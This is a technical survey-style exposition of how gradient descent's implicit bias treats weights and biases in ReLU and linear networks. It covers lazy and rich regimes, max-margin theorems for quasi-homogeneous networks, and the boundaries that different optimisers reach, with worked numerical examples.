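The rich limit can be hard to reach. In the two-layer diagonal network, α may need to be exponentially small, and parameters near zero take a long time to start growing. Networks with three or more layers need only a polynomially small α. Standard starting values seem to fall near the edge of the lazy regime. Woodworth and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 5,000 hidden neurons on the handwritten digits of MNIST until it classified every training image correctly. The test error was about 1.4% with starting values at most twice the standard size, and 2.4% with values at least 50 times that size. Training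 only the output layer gave a test error of 2.7%.

### Starting scale and final loss in classification

With the exponential loss, the starting point stops mattering if training continues forever. But a large enough starting scale α keeps training lazy for any fixed length of time, so the result depends on how α compares with the amount of training. *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (Moroshko, Woodworth and colleagues, 2020) shows that diagonal networks of L layers leave the lazy regime when log(1/loss) is comparable to α^L.

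Reaching a loss of ε requires outputs of about log(1/ε), but the network acts as a linear model only while its outputs are small compared with α^L. Lowering the loss therefore has the same effect as shrinking the starting scale in regression. If the examples with the smallest margins stay the same during training, the classifier first approaches the lazy limit and then gradually moves towards the solution with the smallest Σ|βᵢ|.

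Moving from the lazy regime to the rich limit requires extremely small losses. For a two-layer diagonal network trained on three points, Moroshko and colleagues calculate that with α = 100, training leaves the lazy regime at a loss of about 10^(−8700). Even with α = 1, getting close to the rich limit takes a loss of about 10^(−434), which is too small for double-precision arithmetic to represent. They could simulate these stages only by dividing each gradient by the loss. At moderate initialisation scales and realistic losses, the classifiers matched neither limit, though adding layers helped, as in regression.

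The bias shrinks just as slowly. One example is a two-layer diagonal network with α = 1, trained on a single point, x = 2 with label +1. In the lazy limit, the bias supplies 20% of the output. Its share falls to 16% by the time the loss is 10^(−5), to 4.5% at 10^(−100), and only to 2.2% at 10^(−434), although its limit is zero. Even a correct theorem about the limit can therefore be of little use for predicting the bias in a network trained in practice.

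### How starting biases determine where a wide network bends

Very wide networks can be lazy even with ordinary starting values. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression* (Jin and Montúfar, 2020) studies two-layer ReLU networks with n hidden neurons, biases in both layers and squared loss. The hidden weights and biases start with size about 1, and the output weights with size about 1/√n.

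These sizes determine which parameters change most during training. The derivative of the output with respect to an output weight is the activation of its neuron, which is of order 1. The derivative with respect to a hidden weight or bias has the output weight as a factor, so it is of order 1/√n. The change in the function is spread over n neurons and comes almost entirely from the output weights. Jin and Montúfar prove that, in the linear approximation, all the hidden weights together move a distance of order 1/n, as do all the hidden biases. Training the output weights alone gives almost the same function.

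The hidden biases thus barely move, but their starting values still help to determine the learned function because they fix the positions of the kinks. Changing the output weights of the neurons with kinks in a short interval around x by Δⱼ adds ΣΔⱼ|wⱼ| to the change in slope across that interval. Gradient descent keeps ΣΔⱼ² as small as possible. For a given added slope change s, this sum is smallest when each Δⱼ is proportional to |wⱼ|, and it then equals s²/Σwⱼ². The same slope change therefore requires a smaller ΣΔⱼ² in an interval with many kinks or large input weights.

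As the number of neurons grows, adding up these costs gives

∫ g″(x)²/ζ(x) dx,

where g is the difference between the learned function and the starting function. The quantity ζ(x) is the density of kinks at x multiplied by the average squared input weight of the neurons that have their kinks there. Jin and Montúfar prove that the trained network is within about 1/√n of the function that minimises this integral while fitting the data. For technical reasons, they first subtract a suitable straight line from the targets, or add a direct connection from input to output.

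If the hidden weights and biases are Gaussian with variance 1, then ζ(x) is proportional to 1/(1 + x²)², and the same curvature is penalised 25 times as much at x = 2 as at x = 0. This ratio rises to about 1,700 if the bias variance is 0.1, because most of the kinks then start close to zero. The minimum-norm penalty √(1 + t²) from the previous section also grows with distance from zero, but much more slowly. The minimum-norm penalty adds up absolute slope changes, which permits sharp kinks, whereas the lazy penalty squares the curvature, which spreads the bending out.

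A uniform distribution removes the preference for bending near zero over part of the line. If the weights are uniform between −1 and 1 and the biases between −2 and 2, ζ is constant for x between −2 and 2. If the data lie in that range, the function added by training is a natural cubic spline, a standard smooth curve through the data. Outside the range, the penalty on curvature rises, and at x = 4 it is 16 times as high as inside it. Jin and Montúfar show that a suitable joint distribution of weights and biases can produce any penalty 1/ζ for which the integral of ζ is finite.

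Starting all the hidden biases at zero, a common choice in practice, puts every kink at x = 0. The linear approximation can then bend only there, so it can't fit most datasets, and the theorem doesn't apply. The network can fit those datasets only if the biases move far enough that training is no longer lazy.

### Training only the biases

The hidden biases hardly move in Jin and Montúfar's setting because the output weights can fit the data more easily. If nothing else can change, the hidden biases can fit the data themselves. In *Bias-Only Training Dynamics in ReLU Networks*, Chaudhari and Moura (2026) analysed two-layer ReLU networks where gradient flow on the squared loss trains the hidden biases while the random weights stay fixed.

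Changing a neuron's bias changes the output only on inputs that activate the neuron, and by the same amount on each. Each input therefore influences training only through its activation code, the list of neurons it activates. Bias updates change the output by the same amount on any two inputs with the same code, even if the inputs are far apart.

While the training inputs keep the same codes, the output is a linear function of the biases and training is ordinary least squares. If the codes allow an exact fit, gradient flow moves the biases to the nearest exact fit, by the same argument as for linear regression. When a bias changes enough to switch its neuron on or off for some training input, that input's code changes and training becomes a new least-squares problem.

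Chaudhari and Moura tested this on 30 training inputs in five dimensions. With 256 hidden neurons, training changed the state of 12.5% of the neurons (32) on a typical training input. With 16,384 neurons, it changed the state of 1.4%, although this was a larger number of neurons (231). Over the same widths, the difference between the trained network's test predictions and those of least squares on the initial codes fell from 17% to 1.5% of the change that training made.

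The implicit regularisation here acts only on biases, and it keeps them near their starting values as it would weights. But the study doesn't measure how much biases contribute when the weights can also change. In Jin and Montúfar's networks, the hidden biases contribute very little.

### Small starts and the smallest norm

A ReLU network trained with squared loss from very small initial parameters reaches the minimum-norm interpolator only under some conditions. That interpolator is the solution nearest to zero, but the parameters don't move in a straight line during training, so they may end at a different solution.

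Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2022), in *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks for square loss*, proved that in the limit of a small start, gradient flow on a two-layer ReLU network converges to an exact fit with the smallest possible parameter norm, under certain conditions. The training inputs must be orthogonal, and each neuron must start with an output weight equal in size to the norm of its input weight vector. Some neuron with a positive output weight must also be active on all the examples with positive targets, and some neuron with a negative output weight must be active on all those with negative targets.

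The proof divides training into several phases. At first the neurons stay tiny but turn towards a few directions. The useful neurons with positive output weights turn towards the sum of the positively labelled inputs, each multiplied by its target. They then grow together until they fit all the positive targets, while the other neurons stay small. A second group later does the same for the negative targets. If the starting scale is λ, the process takes time of order log(1/λ).

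Boursier and colleagues remark that appending a 1 to every input brings in the biases without changing the results. The extended inputs must then be at right angles to each other, so every pair of original inputs must have a dot product of −1. This is so restrictive that, with one-dimensional inputs, at most two training examples can satisfy it, such as x = 1 and x = −1. If their targets are 2 and 1, the neurons turn towards 2·(1, 1) + 1·(−1, 1) = (1, 3), and the network learns ½σ(x + 3). Its bias is three times its weight, and its graph is a straight line across the data.

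Boursier and colleagues expected the result to hold beyond orthogonal inputs, apart from degenerate cases. But Vardi and Shamir (2020) had already proved, in *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, that even for a single ReLU neuron, no explicit function of the parameters can describe the implicit regularisation exactly. As *Implicit Regularization Towards Rank Minimization in ReLU Networks* (2022) explains, only a trivial function is also minimised whenever gradient flow converges to a global minimum of the loss, which rules out the norm.

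A small example shows how a ReLU can cause this. Let the model be σ(w·x), starting very close to zero and active on all three training examples:

| Input | Target |
|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| (1, −1, 1) | 0 |
| (0, 0.01, 0) | 0.02 |

The third input is so short that the neuron learns it long after the others. Gradient flow first fits the other two and brings w close to (1, 0.5, −0.5). Fitting the third example then slowly raises the second weight to 2. This switches the neuron off on the second example, so that example no longer affects training. The third weight keeps the −0.5 it gained from fitting the second example, and training ends near (1, 2, −0.5). The vector (1, 2, 0) also fits all three examples and is shorter, with a squared length of 5 instead of 5.25.

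Adding a bias does not prevent the problem. For any three linearly independent inputs, there is a direction along which all three have the same component. Rotating the axes so that one lies along this direction, and rescaling the inputs, turns that component into a constant input of 1. The same example then describes a neuron with two inputs and a bias. Neither the rotation nor the rescaling changes which exact fit gradient flow reaches.

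Vardi and Shamir also give an approximate description, showing that the solution's distance from the start is at most twice the smallest possible. Gradient descent may not reach the nearest solution because part of the ReLU is flat, since a single neuron with a strictly increasing activation does reach it.

In larger models, training from a small initialisation can lead to a solution other than the one with the smallest parameter norm. In Woodworth and colleagues' diagonal networks with L ≥ 3 layers, the rich limit under squared loss minimises Σ|βᵢ|, whereas minimising the parameter norm would minimise Σ|βᵢ|^(2/L), which can select a different solution. *Learning a Neuron by a Shallow ReLU Network* (2023) studies two-layer networks trained on the outputs of a single ReLU neuron, with inputs correlated with that neuron. From a small initialisation, gradient flow reaches a fit of the lowest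 possible rank, in which the neurons align in one direction. The exact fit with the smallest norm can be a different network.

Typical high-dimensional data lie between these cases, because random inputs in many dimensions are nearly at right angles. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (Lai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies models with one or two ReLU neurons, fixed output signs and no biases. With high probability, the distance between gradient descent's solution and the minimum-norm solution is of order √(n/‖λ‖₁), where n is the number of examples and ‖λ‖₁ is the average squared length of an input. For standard Gaussian inputs in d dimensions, this is √(n/d).

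Lai and colleagues describe the two solutions as very close but not identical. They are close in absolute distance, but the minimum-norm solution also gets shorter as the dimension grows. When the inputs are nearly at right angles to each other, its length is of order √(n/‖λ‖₁), as is the distance between the solutions. If a fixed proportion of the targets are negative, the distance therefore remains a roughly constant fraction of the minimum-norm solution's length, however high the dimension.

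For the single neuron, the gap comes from the first step of training. The neuron starts active on every example, including those with negative targets, which it can't fit. The first step moves the weights away from those inputs and switches the neuron off on them, and later steps don't undo that movement. The theorem assumes steps large enough for this to matter, so the gap should be smaller when the steps are much smaller. If all the targets are positive, the gap disappears.

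The result probably extends to first-layer biases more easily than Boursier and colleagues' theorem does. Appending a 1 to each input adds only 1 to the dot products between inputs, and Lai and colleagues say their techniques need those products to be small compared with the inputs' squared lengths, but not necessarily zero. When d is much larger than n, an extra 1 makes little difference. For the same reason, the bias would supply only a small part of the fit, unless the inputs were scaled so that their squared lengths were no longer large compared with n.

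## Biases in the later layers of a deep network

Max-margin theory treats a first-layer bias like a weight because the two scale together. Biases in later layers have to scale faster, which breaks homogeneity. Two theorems cover this case, and which one applies depends on whether the network could separate the training data without the later-layer biases. In one theorem, the norm in the max-margin problem contains only the output bias. In the other, every bias after the first layer becomes negligible compared with the weights.

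### Scaling rates

The scaling described in the first section multiplies the weights by c, each bias in layer l by c^l and the output by c^L. Kunin and colleagues express this by giving each parameter θᵢ a rate λᵢ, such that multiplying every θᵢ by e^(λᵢα) multiplies the output by e^α for every α. Setting c = e^(α/L) gives a rate of 1/L for every weight and l/L for every bias in layer l. In a four-layer network, the weights and first-layer biases have rate ¼, the biases of the next two layers have rates ½ and ¾, and the output bias has rate 1. Doubling the output therefore requires multiplying the weights by 1.19 and the output bias by 2.

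Other rates are possible. In a two-layer network, for example, W₁ and b₁ could have rate 0.3 and W₂ rate 0.7. The output bias always has rate 1, because the network adds it directly to the output. Kunin and colleagues prove that all choices of rates that meet their theorem's conditions lead to the same KKT points.

In terms of these rates, the corrected Euler's identity from the first section becomes

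Σ λᵢθᵢ ∂f/∂θᵢ = f.

With this identity in place of the original one, much of Lyu and Li's proof for homogeneous networks still works.

### Why the highest rate dominates the norm

The effect of unequal rates is easiest to see in a sum of homogeneous models that share no parameters, which Nacson and colleagues analysed. A two-layer ReLU network is a sum of this kind. Its output bias is a model of order 1, and everything else is a model of order 2. Suppose that an output bias v and other parameters u give a margin of 1. Multiplying v by γ and u by √γ raises the margin to γ, and the squared norm becomes

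γ²v² + γ‖u‖².

At a margin of 100, the squared norm is 10,000v² + 100‖u‖². As the margin grows, the first term matters more, so the network with the smallest norm is the one with the smallest |v|, even if it needs a much larger u.

The same argument applies to an ensemble that sums the outputs of bias-free ReLU networks of different depths. The shallowest network has the lowest order, so its parameters have the highest rate. Nacson and colleagues show that the ensemble discards this network if the others can separate the data without it. They call this surprising, because deeper networks are usually harder to train. Their theorem describes the parameters with the lowest loss at each norm, which gradient descent may not reach.

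A network of three or more layers with biases is not a sum of separate models. The bias b₂ reaches the output through the weights W₃, which the rest of the network also uses. Kunin and colleagues' theorem covers this case, and it concerns gradient flow itself. It shows that the suitably rescaled parameters converge to a KKT point of the problem

minimise ½ Σ λᵢθᵢ² over the highest-rate parameters only, subject to a margin of at least 1.

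In a fully connected ReLU network with biases in every layer, the sum has a single term, the square of the output bias.

A short calculation shows where this problem comes from. Suppose that late in training the parameters follow the curve θᵢ = e^(λᵢα)θᵢ*, where θ* has a margin of 1 and α keeps growing. Along this curve, the velocity of each parameter is proportional to λᵢθᵢ. Under gradient flow, the velocity is also Σⱼ e^(−qⱼ) ∂qⱼ/∂θᵢ. Quasi-homogeneity makes each derivative ∂qⱼ/∂θᵢ equal to e^((1−λᵢ)α) times its value at θ*. Equating the two expressions for the velocity and collecting the powers of e^α gives

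e^(2λᵢα) λᵢθᵢ* = Σⱼ cⱼ ∂qⱼ/∂θᵢ(θ*),

where the numbers cⱼ ≥ 0 are the same for every parameter. Now divide both sides by e^(2λ_max α), where λ_max is the highest rate, and write μⱼ for the rescaled cⱼ. For a highest-rate parameter, the left side becomes λ_max θᵢ*. For any other parameter, it shrinks to zero as α grows, which leaves

0 = Σⱼ μⱼ ∂qⱼ/∂θᵢ(θ*).

These are the KKT conditions of a problem whose objective contains only the highest-rate parameters. The other parameters appear only in the constraints. In the four-layer network, once the margin reaches 100, the left side has shrunk by a factor of 10 for the third-layer biases and 1,000 for the weights.

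### Data that require the output bias

Kunin and colleagues assume gradient flow on the exponential loss and extend the result to cross-entropy. As in Lyu and Li's theorem, the total loss must fall below 1 at some time. They also assume that the parameters, each rescaled according to its rate, converge. Ji and Telgarsky proved the corresponding statement for homogeneous networks, but here it remains an assumption.

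The most restrictive assumption is conditional separability. It requires that when every parameter setting that classifies the training data correctly is rescaled to a common size using the rates, the size of the highest-rate parameters is always at least some fixed positive value. The network therefore cannot classify the data correctly with those parameters set to zero.

The smallest network that shows the effect is a two-layer linear one with an output bias,

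f(x) = awx + b.

Here a and w can have rate ½, and b has rate 1. Let the training examples be x = 4 with label +1 and x = 1 with label −1. With b = 0 the output has the same sign at both inputs, so the network needs its bias. Writing s for the product aw, the constraints are

4s + b ≥ 1 and −s − b ≥ 1.

At a KKT point, the condition for a is w(4μ₁ − μ₂) = 0, so μ₂ = 4μ₁. Both multipliers must be positive, because otherwise b would be zero. Both examples therefore lie exactly on the margin, which gives s = 2/3 and b = −5/3 and puts the boundary at 2.5, halfway between the examples. A standard SVM would put the boundary in the same place, even though it does not penalise the bias and the objective here penalises only the bias.

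The bias also comes to dominate the norm. If a and w start equal, they stay equal and each is √s, while the bias grows in proportion to s. When s reaches 10, a and w are each about 3.2 and b is about −24, so the bias makes up 97% of the squared norm. The bias is the only parameter in the minimum-norm problem because it has to grow faster than the others, so being in that problem doesn't imply that a parameter stays small.

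### Discarding parameters that are not needed

Many ReLU networks don't meet the conditional separability assumption. A neuron in the last hidden layer with zero incoming weights and a positive bias has the same output for every input. With a suitable output weight, it can replace the output bias. If a network can separate the data with one neuron in that layer left free for this purpose, it can do so with an output bias of zero, and the theorem doesn't apply. Kunin and colleagues say that whether a fully connected network with biases meets the assumption depends on the data.

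For the remaining cases they conjecture that, for some cut-off rate, gradient flow discards all parameters with higher rates and minimises the norm of the parameters at the cut-off. Here, "discards" means that these parameters are zero in the rescaled limit, though their actual values may still grow. Nacson and colleagues made a similar conjecture informally.

In an L-layer ReLU network, the output bias would be eliminated first, then the biases of layer L − 1, and so on down the layers. If the network needs none of its later biases, the process ends at rate 1/L, which the weights share with the first-layer biases. The remaining problem is the ordinary max-margin problem for a network with biases only in its first layer.

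The small network above illustrates the obstacle to a proof. Kunin and colleagues' smoothed normalised margin is log(1/𝓛) divided by a power of √(Σ λᵢθᵢ²), and their proof needs this ratio to have an upper bound. For the examples at 4 and 1, the ratio tends to 0.6. Moving the second example from 1 to −1 lets the network separate the data without b. The margin then grows like s while the denominator grows only like √s, so the ratio has no upper bound.

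### The two-ball experiment

Kunin and colleagues tested the theorem and the conjecture on a linear classifier without biases, in which some weights have the highest rate. The inputs fill two balls of radius r, centred at μ and −μ, where μ has length 1. The classifier must separate the balls with a plane through the origin. They measured the classifier's robustness, which is the distance from the plane to the nearest point of either ball.

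In the homogeneous model, each coefficient of the classifier is a single parameter. In the quasi-homogeneous model, the coefficients of some coordinates are single parameters, with rate 1, and the others are products of several parameters, with lower rates. Let ρ be the length of the projection of μ onto the lower-rate coordinates. If r exceeds ρ, the lower-rate coordinates alone can't separate the balls, so the theorem applies.

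The homogeneous model's classifier points along μ, and its robustness is 1 − r. For the quasi-homogeneous model, the robustness at the solution of the max-margin problem is

√(1 − ρ²/r²) · (√(1 − ρ²) − √(r² − ρ²)).

With ρ = 0.5 and r = 0.6, this is 0.295, compared with 0.4 for the homogeneous model. Robustness is lower because the classifier has a smaller component along the highest-rate coordinates. When the classifier is scaled to length 1, that component has length 0.55, compared with 0.87 in the homogeneous model.

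As the balls' radius r falls towards ρ, the quasi-homogeneous model's robustness falls to zero, even though smaller balls are farther apart and should be easier to separate. Just above r = 0.5, the homogeneous classifier's decision boundary is nearly 0.5 from each ball, while the quasi-homogeneous classifier's boundary nearly touches them.

The experiment used three coordinates, with μ = (0.87, 0.43, 0.25) and products of one, five and ten parameters. For 100 values of r, Kunin and colleagues sampled 10,000 points from the surfaces of the balls and simulated gradient flow. The coefficient of the first coordinate collapsed as r fell to 0.5. Below that radius, the robustness rose again, then collapsed a second time at r = 0.25, where the third coordinate alone can separate the balls. The conjecture predicts this pattern. At r = 0.4, applying the robustness formula to the two remaining coordinates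 gives 0.094, while the homogeneous model has a robustness of 0.6.

The experiment supports the general mechanism but does not measure any bias, because the model is linear and its highest-rate parameters are weights. It also shows that preferring a small norm can make a classifier worse when the norm leaves out most of the parameters.

### Networks with normalisation layers

Normalisation layers change the rates, and therefore how the last layer's biases enter the norm. Suppose a network normalises the activations of its last hidden layer to a mean of zero and a length of 1. Multiplying the earlier weights by a constant then has no effect on the output, so those parameters can have rate 0. Only the last layer determines the scale of the output, and its weights and biases all have rate 1. Its biases therefore enter the norm exactly as its weights do, as in a linear classifier with an intercept.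 According to Kunin and colleagues, ResNet-18 has this property.

Kunin and colleagues use this to explain neural collapse, a pattern that often appears after a deep classifier has fitted its training data. The last hidden layer maps all examples of a class to one point, and the points for the different classes are equally far apart. They prove that every global optimum of the max-margin problem has this form, assuming that the earlier layers can produce any normalised activations, that every class has at least one example, and that the last hidden layer has at least as many neurons as there are classes. At the optimum, the last layer's biases are all zero. Since training is only guaranteed to reach a KKT point, it may end at a solution without neural collapse.

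### The limit of a near-homogeneous network

Cai and colleagues approach later biases from the other side. They multiply all the parameters by the same number r and ask what function remains as r grows. They call the limit

f_H(θ; x) = lim f(rθ; x) / r^L as r → ∞

the homogenisation of the network. The input x stays fixed.

For a ReLU network with biases in every layer, one can work out the limit layer by layer. The first layer's weights and biases scale together, so its output is simply r times larger. The second layer multiplies this signal by rW₂, but its bias is only rb₂. Before the ReLU, its neurons therefore have inputs

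r²(W₂σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂/r).

Each further layer adds another factor of r to the signal, and a bias in layer l ends up divided by r^(l−1). Taking r to infinity leaves

f_H(θ; x) = W_L σ( … W₂σ(W₁x + b₁) … ).

In the limit of large r, only the first-layer biases still affect the rescaled output. In the numerical example from the first section, where W₁ = b₁ = W₂ = x = 1 and b₂ = 3, the rescaled output is 2 + 3/r, which is 5 at r = 1, 2.3 at r = 10 and 2.03 at r = 100.

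The max-margin problem in Cai and colleagues' theorem is to minimise ‖θ‖² subject to yᵢf_H(θ; xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every example. The norm includes all the biases, but those after the first layer don't affect the constraints, so they are zero in any solution. The first-layer biases affect both the norm and the constraints, as they do in Lyu and Li's problem.

The theorem requires the loss to be low enough for f_H to dominate the output. Cai and colleagues bound the difference between f and f_H by a polynomial p(‖θ‖) whose degree is less than L. They assume that at some time the total loss falls below e^(−p(‖θ‖)). Since the smallest margin is at least log(1/𝓛), it follows that

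smallest qᵢ ≥ log(1/𝓛) > p(‖θ‖) ≥ |f − f_H|.

Removing the later biases would therefore not change the predicted class of any training example. For a homogeneous network, p is zero and the condition reduces to Lyu and Li's requirement that the total loss be below 1.

From that time on, a modified normalised margin rises and the parameters converge in direction. Cai and colleagues prove this convergence, whereas Kunin and colleagues have to assume it. The gradient flow results so far cover ReLU networks.

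The last step, which shows that the limit is a KKT point, requires the output to be continuously differentiable in the parameters, so it excludes plain ReLU networks. It also requires the rescaled gradient to have a well-behaved limit, which makes f_H continuously differentiable away from zero. Smooth substitutes for the ReLU, such as softplus and GELU, don't satisfy this condition because they become ReLUs or similar functions when the parameters are large. Squared ReLUs and linear networks satisfy it. For gradient descent with finite steps, all the results require a twice differentiable output, but the step size can be arbitrarily large if the loss is proportionally small.

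### How fast the later biases can grow

The later biases become negligible in a plain ReLU network even without the KKT result. This follows from the rates that Cai and colleagues prove for gradient flow. In a network of order L, the loss falls like 1/(t (log t)^(2−2/L)) and the parameter norm grows like (log t)^(1/L).

A bias in layer l affects the output through the L − l weight matrices that come after it. The derivative of the output with respect to that layer's biases is therefore at most ‖θ‖^(L−l) in size, and the biases move at a speed of at most 𝓛‖θ‖^(L−l). Substituting the two rates gives a bound on the speed of order

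(1/t) · (log t)^(−1 + (2−l)/L).

Integrating over time gives a different result for each layer:

| Layer of the bias | Upper bound on its growth |
|---|---|
| 1 | (log t)^(1/L), the same as the norm |
| 2 | log log t |
| 3 or later | stays bounded |

The norm grows faster than any of the bounds after the first row, so the later biases' share of the norm tends to zero. In a network with three or more layers, the output bias doesn't go to infinity. With the examples at 4 and 1, by contrast, the output bias outgrew all the other parameters.

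A bias can determine a prediction even when it makes up a negligible share of the norm. For example, at an input that activates no hidden neurons, a two-layer network's output is just b₂. The sign of b₂ then determines the predicted class, however small b₂ is compared with the weights. The theorem's constraints involve only the training examples, where f_H is never zero.

### A two-layer linear network that does not need its bias

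The network f(x) = awx + b shows how slowly a later bias becomes negligible. The examples are x = 4 with label +1 and x = −1 with label −1, as in the section on linear classifiers. Any positive aw separates them with b = 0. The output is a polynomial in the parameters, so Cai and colleagues' KKT result applies. The homogenisation is awx, and the max-margin solution is a = w = 1 and b = 0, which puts the boundary at x = 0.

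Suppose again that a and w start equal and positive, and so stay equal. With s = aw, the margins of the two examples are 4s + b and s − b. Under the exponential loss,

ds/dt = 2s(4e^(−(4s+b)) + e^(−(s−b))) and db/dt = e^(−(4s+b)) − e^(−(s−b)).

The factor 2s appears because s is a product, and each factor speeds up the growth of the other. The example at −1 has the smaller margin, and its terms soon dominate both equations. Keeping only those terms and dividing one equation by the other gives

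db/ds ≈ −1/(2s), so b ≈ −½ ln s + C.

As s grows, the bias b keeps growing in magnitude, but only like log s, so the boundary at −b/s tends to zero.

If training starts at a = w = 1 and b = 0, the constant C is about 0.04. Cai and colleagues' condition on the loss holds from early in training. For this network, their polynomial p can be ‖θ‖ itself, and the total loss, which starts at 0.39, falls below e^(−‖θ‖) at about 0.16. The table shows what happens after that.

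| Total loss | a and w | b | Size of b relative to a | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 2.46 | −0.86 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3.55 | −1.23 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| 10⁻¹² | 5.10 | −1.59 | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 15.1 | −2.68 | 0.18 | 0.01 |

The boundary is close to its limit quite early in training, partly because it started nearby. The ratio of the bias to the weights tends to zero, but it has barely fallen when the loss reaches 10⁻¹². Someone who measured only this ratio in a trained network would see little sign of what the theorem predicts.

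The starting value of the bias also has a lasting effect through C. If b starts at 2 instead of 0, then C is about 2, and at a loss of 10⁻⁶ the bias is still positive, at 0.66. The boundary is then at −0.05, only about 0.14 from where it would be if b had started at 0.

For the same data, the one-layer classifier wx + b has its boundary at 1 in the limit, and the SVM has its boundary at 1.5. Factoring the weight into aw doesn't change which functions the model can represent, and gradient descent updates b by the same rule as before. But the bias is now added to a term whose coefficient, aw, grows faster than either a or w, so it loses any influence over where the boundary ends up. The factored model's limiting boundary is also less robust than the SVM's, since it is only 1 away from the nearest example, compared with 2.5 for the SVM.

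### Which theorem applies

For this small network, the position of the negative example determines which theorem applies. If the example is left of 0, the weights alone can separate the data, as Cai and colleagues' theorem requires, and the boundary tends to 0. If it is between 0 and 4, the network can't separate the data without its bias, as Kunin and colleagues' theorem requires, and the boundary tends to the midpoint. The two conditions can't both hold, because the first requires that the network can separate the data without later biases and the second requires that it can't.

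The boundary's limit therefore jumps when the negative example crosses zero. It is 0 when that example is at −0.1 and 2.05 when it is at 0.1, whereas the one-layer classifier's limit moves only from 1.95 to 2.05. After any finite amount of training, the two-layer network's boundary still changes smoothly with the data. The jump in the limit makes the choice of origin even more important than it is for a linear classifier, since shifting all the inputs slightly can change which theorem applies.

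Some cases fall outside both theorems. If the negative example is exactly at zero, awx is zero there and can't classify it, but an arbitrarily small negative b can. The network needs its bias, yet no fixed positive amount of it. Deeper networks leave a wider gap. One example is the three-layer linear network

f(x) = w₃(w₂w₁x + b₂) + b₃

with examples at 4 and 1 that have opposite labels. It can separate them with b₃ = 0 by using b₂, so Kunin and colleagues' assumption fails. Without either bias it can't separate them, so Cai and colleagues' assumption fails too. Only the conjecture covers this network, and it allows for a limit in which b₃ is negligible and the norm contains only b₂.

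A wide ReLU network can fit any labels on distinct inputs using only its weights and first-layer biases. A limit in which all the later biases become negligible therefore always exists, but neither theorem guarantees that training reaches the required loss.

### When the output weights are fixed

A later bias can also have the same rate as the weights if some layers don't train. Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data*, studied the network

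f(x) = σ(wx + b) + σ(−wx + b) + g,

in which both output weights are fixed at 1. The three trainable parameters are the input weight w, a hidden bias b shared by the two neurons, and the output bias g. Multiplying all three by c multiplies the output by c, so the network is homogeneous of order 1 and all three count equally in the norm.

The training examples are at −1, 0 and 1, with labels +1, −1 and +1. The max-margin problem is to minimise w² + b² + g² subject to one constraint per example. The two outer examples both require |w| + b + g ≥ 1. The middle one requires −g ≥ 1 if b ≤ 0, and −2b − g ≥ 1 if b > 0, because a positive b activates both neurons at 0. The solution is |w| = 2, b = 0 and g = −1.

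In the limit, the output bias remains, with a fifth of the squared norm, and the hidden bias disappears. This difference comes from the example at zero, not from rates. With g = −1, the outer examples alone would favour |w| = b = 1, with the weight and the hidden bias contributing equally. But a positive hidden bias raises the output at zero, where the label is −1, so g would have to be more negative to offset it.

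Nguyen and colleagues prove that gradient descent with a constant step size converges to this direction if |w| stays larger than |b| throughout training. The weight grows like 2 log t and the output bias like −log t, while the hidden bias tends to zero. The boundary settles at |x| = ½, halfway between the classes. Their proof covers step sizes too large for the usual theory of gradient descent. They leave open what happens when the output weights also train, in which case the output bias would have a higher rate than the other parameters.

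## Optimisers and penalties that treat biases separately

Plain gradient descent treats a first-layer bias like a weight because it measures step length with the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of squares. Other training methods measure step length differently, which changes the norm in the max-margin problem. Explicit penalties can also treat biases separately, most often by excluding them.

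### Steepest descent in a general norm

Steepest descent takes the best step of a given length, so its direction depends on the definition of length. If length is the Euclidean norm, steepest descent is gradient descent. If length is the size of the largest entry, every parameter can move by the full amount without lengthening the step, so the best step moves all the parameters equally far, each in the direction that lowers the loss. This method is sign gradient descent. If length is the sum of the entries' sizes, the best step moves only the parameter with the largest derivative, which is coordinate descent.

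For a neuron whose input is 10, the derivative with respect to the weight is ten times the derivative with respect to the bias, so gradient descent moves the weight ten times as far as the bias. Sign gradient descent moves them equally far, and coordinate descent leaves the bias unchanged.

Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues (2024), in *Flavors of Margin*, extended Lyu and Li's theorem to steepest descent in any norm, with infinitely small steps. Every limit direction is still the direction of a KKT point of the max-margin problem, but the norm in that problem is now the one that defines the steps. Their proof that the smoothed normalised margin S never falls is shorter than Lyu and Li's. Let v be the speed of the parameters in the chosen norm. Steepest descent makes v equal to the gradient's dual norm, which is the largest dot product the gradient has with any vector of length 1, and the loss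 then falls at the rate v². The parameter norm can't grow faster than v, so log S changes at a rate of at least

v² / (𝓛 log(1/𝓛)) − Lv/‖θ‖.

By Euler's identity, L𝓛 log(1/𝓛) is at most −θ · ∇𝓛, which is at most ‖θ‖v by the definition of the dual norm. The first term is therefore at least Lv/‖θ‖, and the difference can't be negative. The argument works only if the same norm measures both the steps and the parameters, so the update rule determines the norm.

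### Two training points under four norms

If the classifier wx + b is trained on x = 10, labelled +1, and x = −3, labelled −1, the constraints are 10w + b ≥ 1 and 3w − b ≥ 1.

| What the solution minimises | Method | w | b | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the sizes of w and b | Coordinate descent | 0.333 | 0 | 0 |
| w² + b² | Gradient descent | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.33 |
| The larger of the two sizes | Sign gradient descent | 0.25 | −0.25 | 1 |
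| Size of w only | SVM with a free intercept | 0.154 | −0.538 | 3.5 |

Late in training, the example at −3 dominates the gradient in the first three rows. The derivative of its loss with respect to w is three times as large as the derivative with respect to b. Gradient descent therefore raises w three times as fast as it lowers b, and the boundary −b/w tends to 1/3. Sign gradient descent changes both at the same speed, so the boundary tends to 1.

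The units of x still matter under sign gradient descent, but less than under gradient descent. If we multiply both inputs by 100 and convert the boundary back to the original units, it moves from 1 to 0.01 under sign gradient descent and from 0.33 to 0.00003 under gradient descent.

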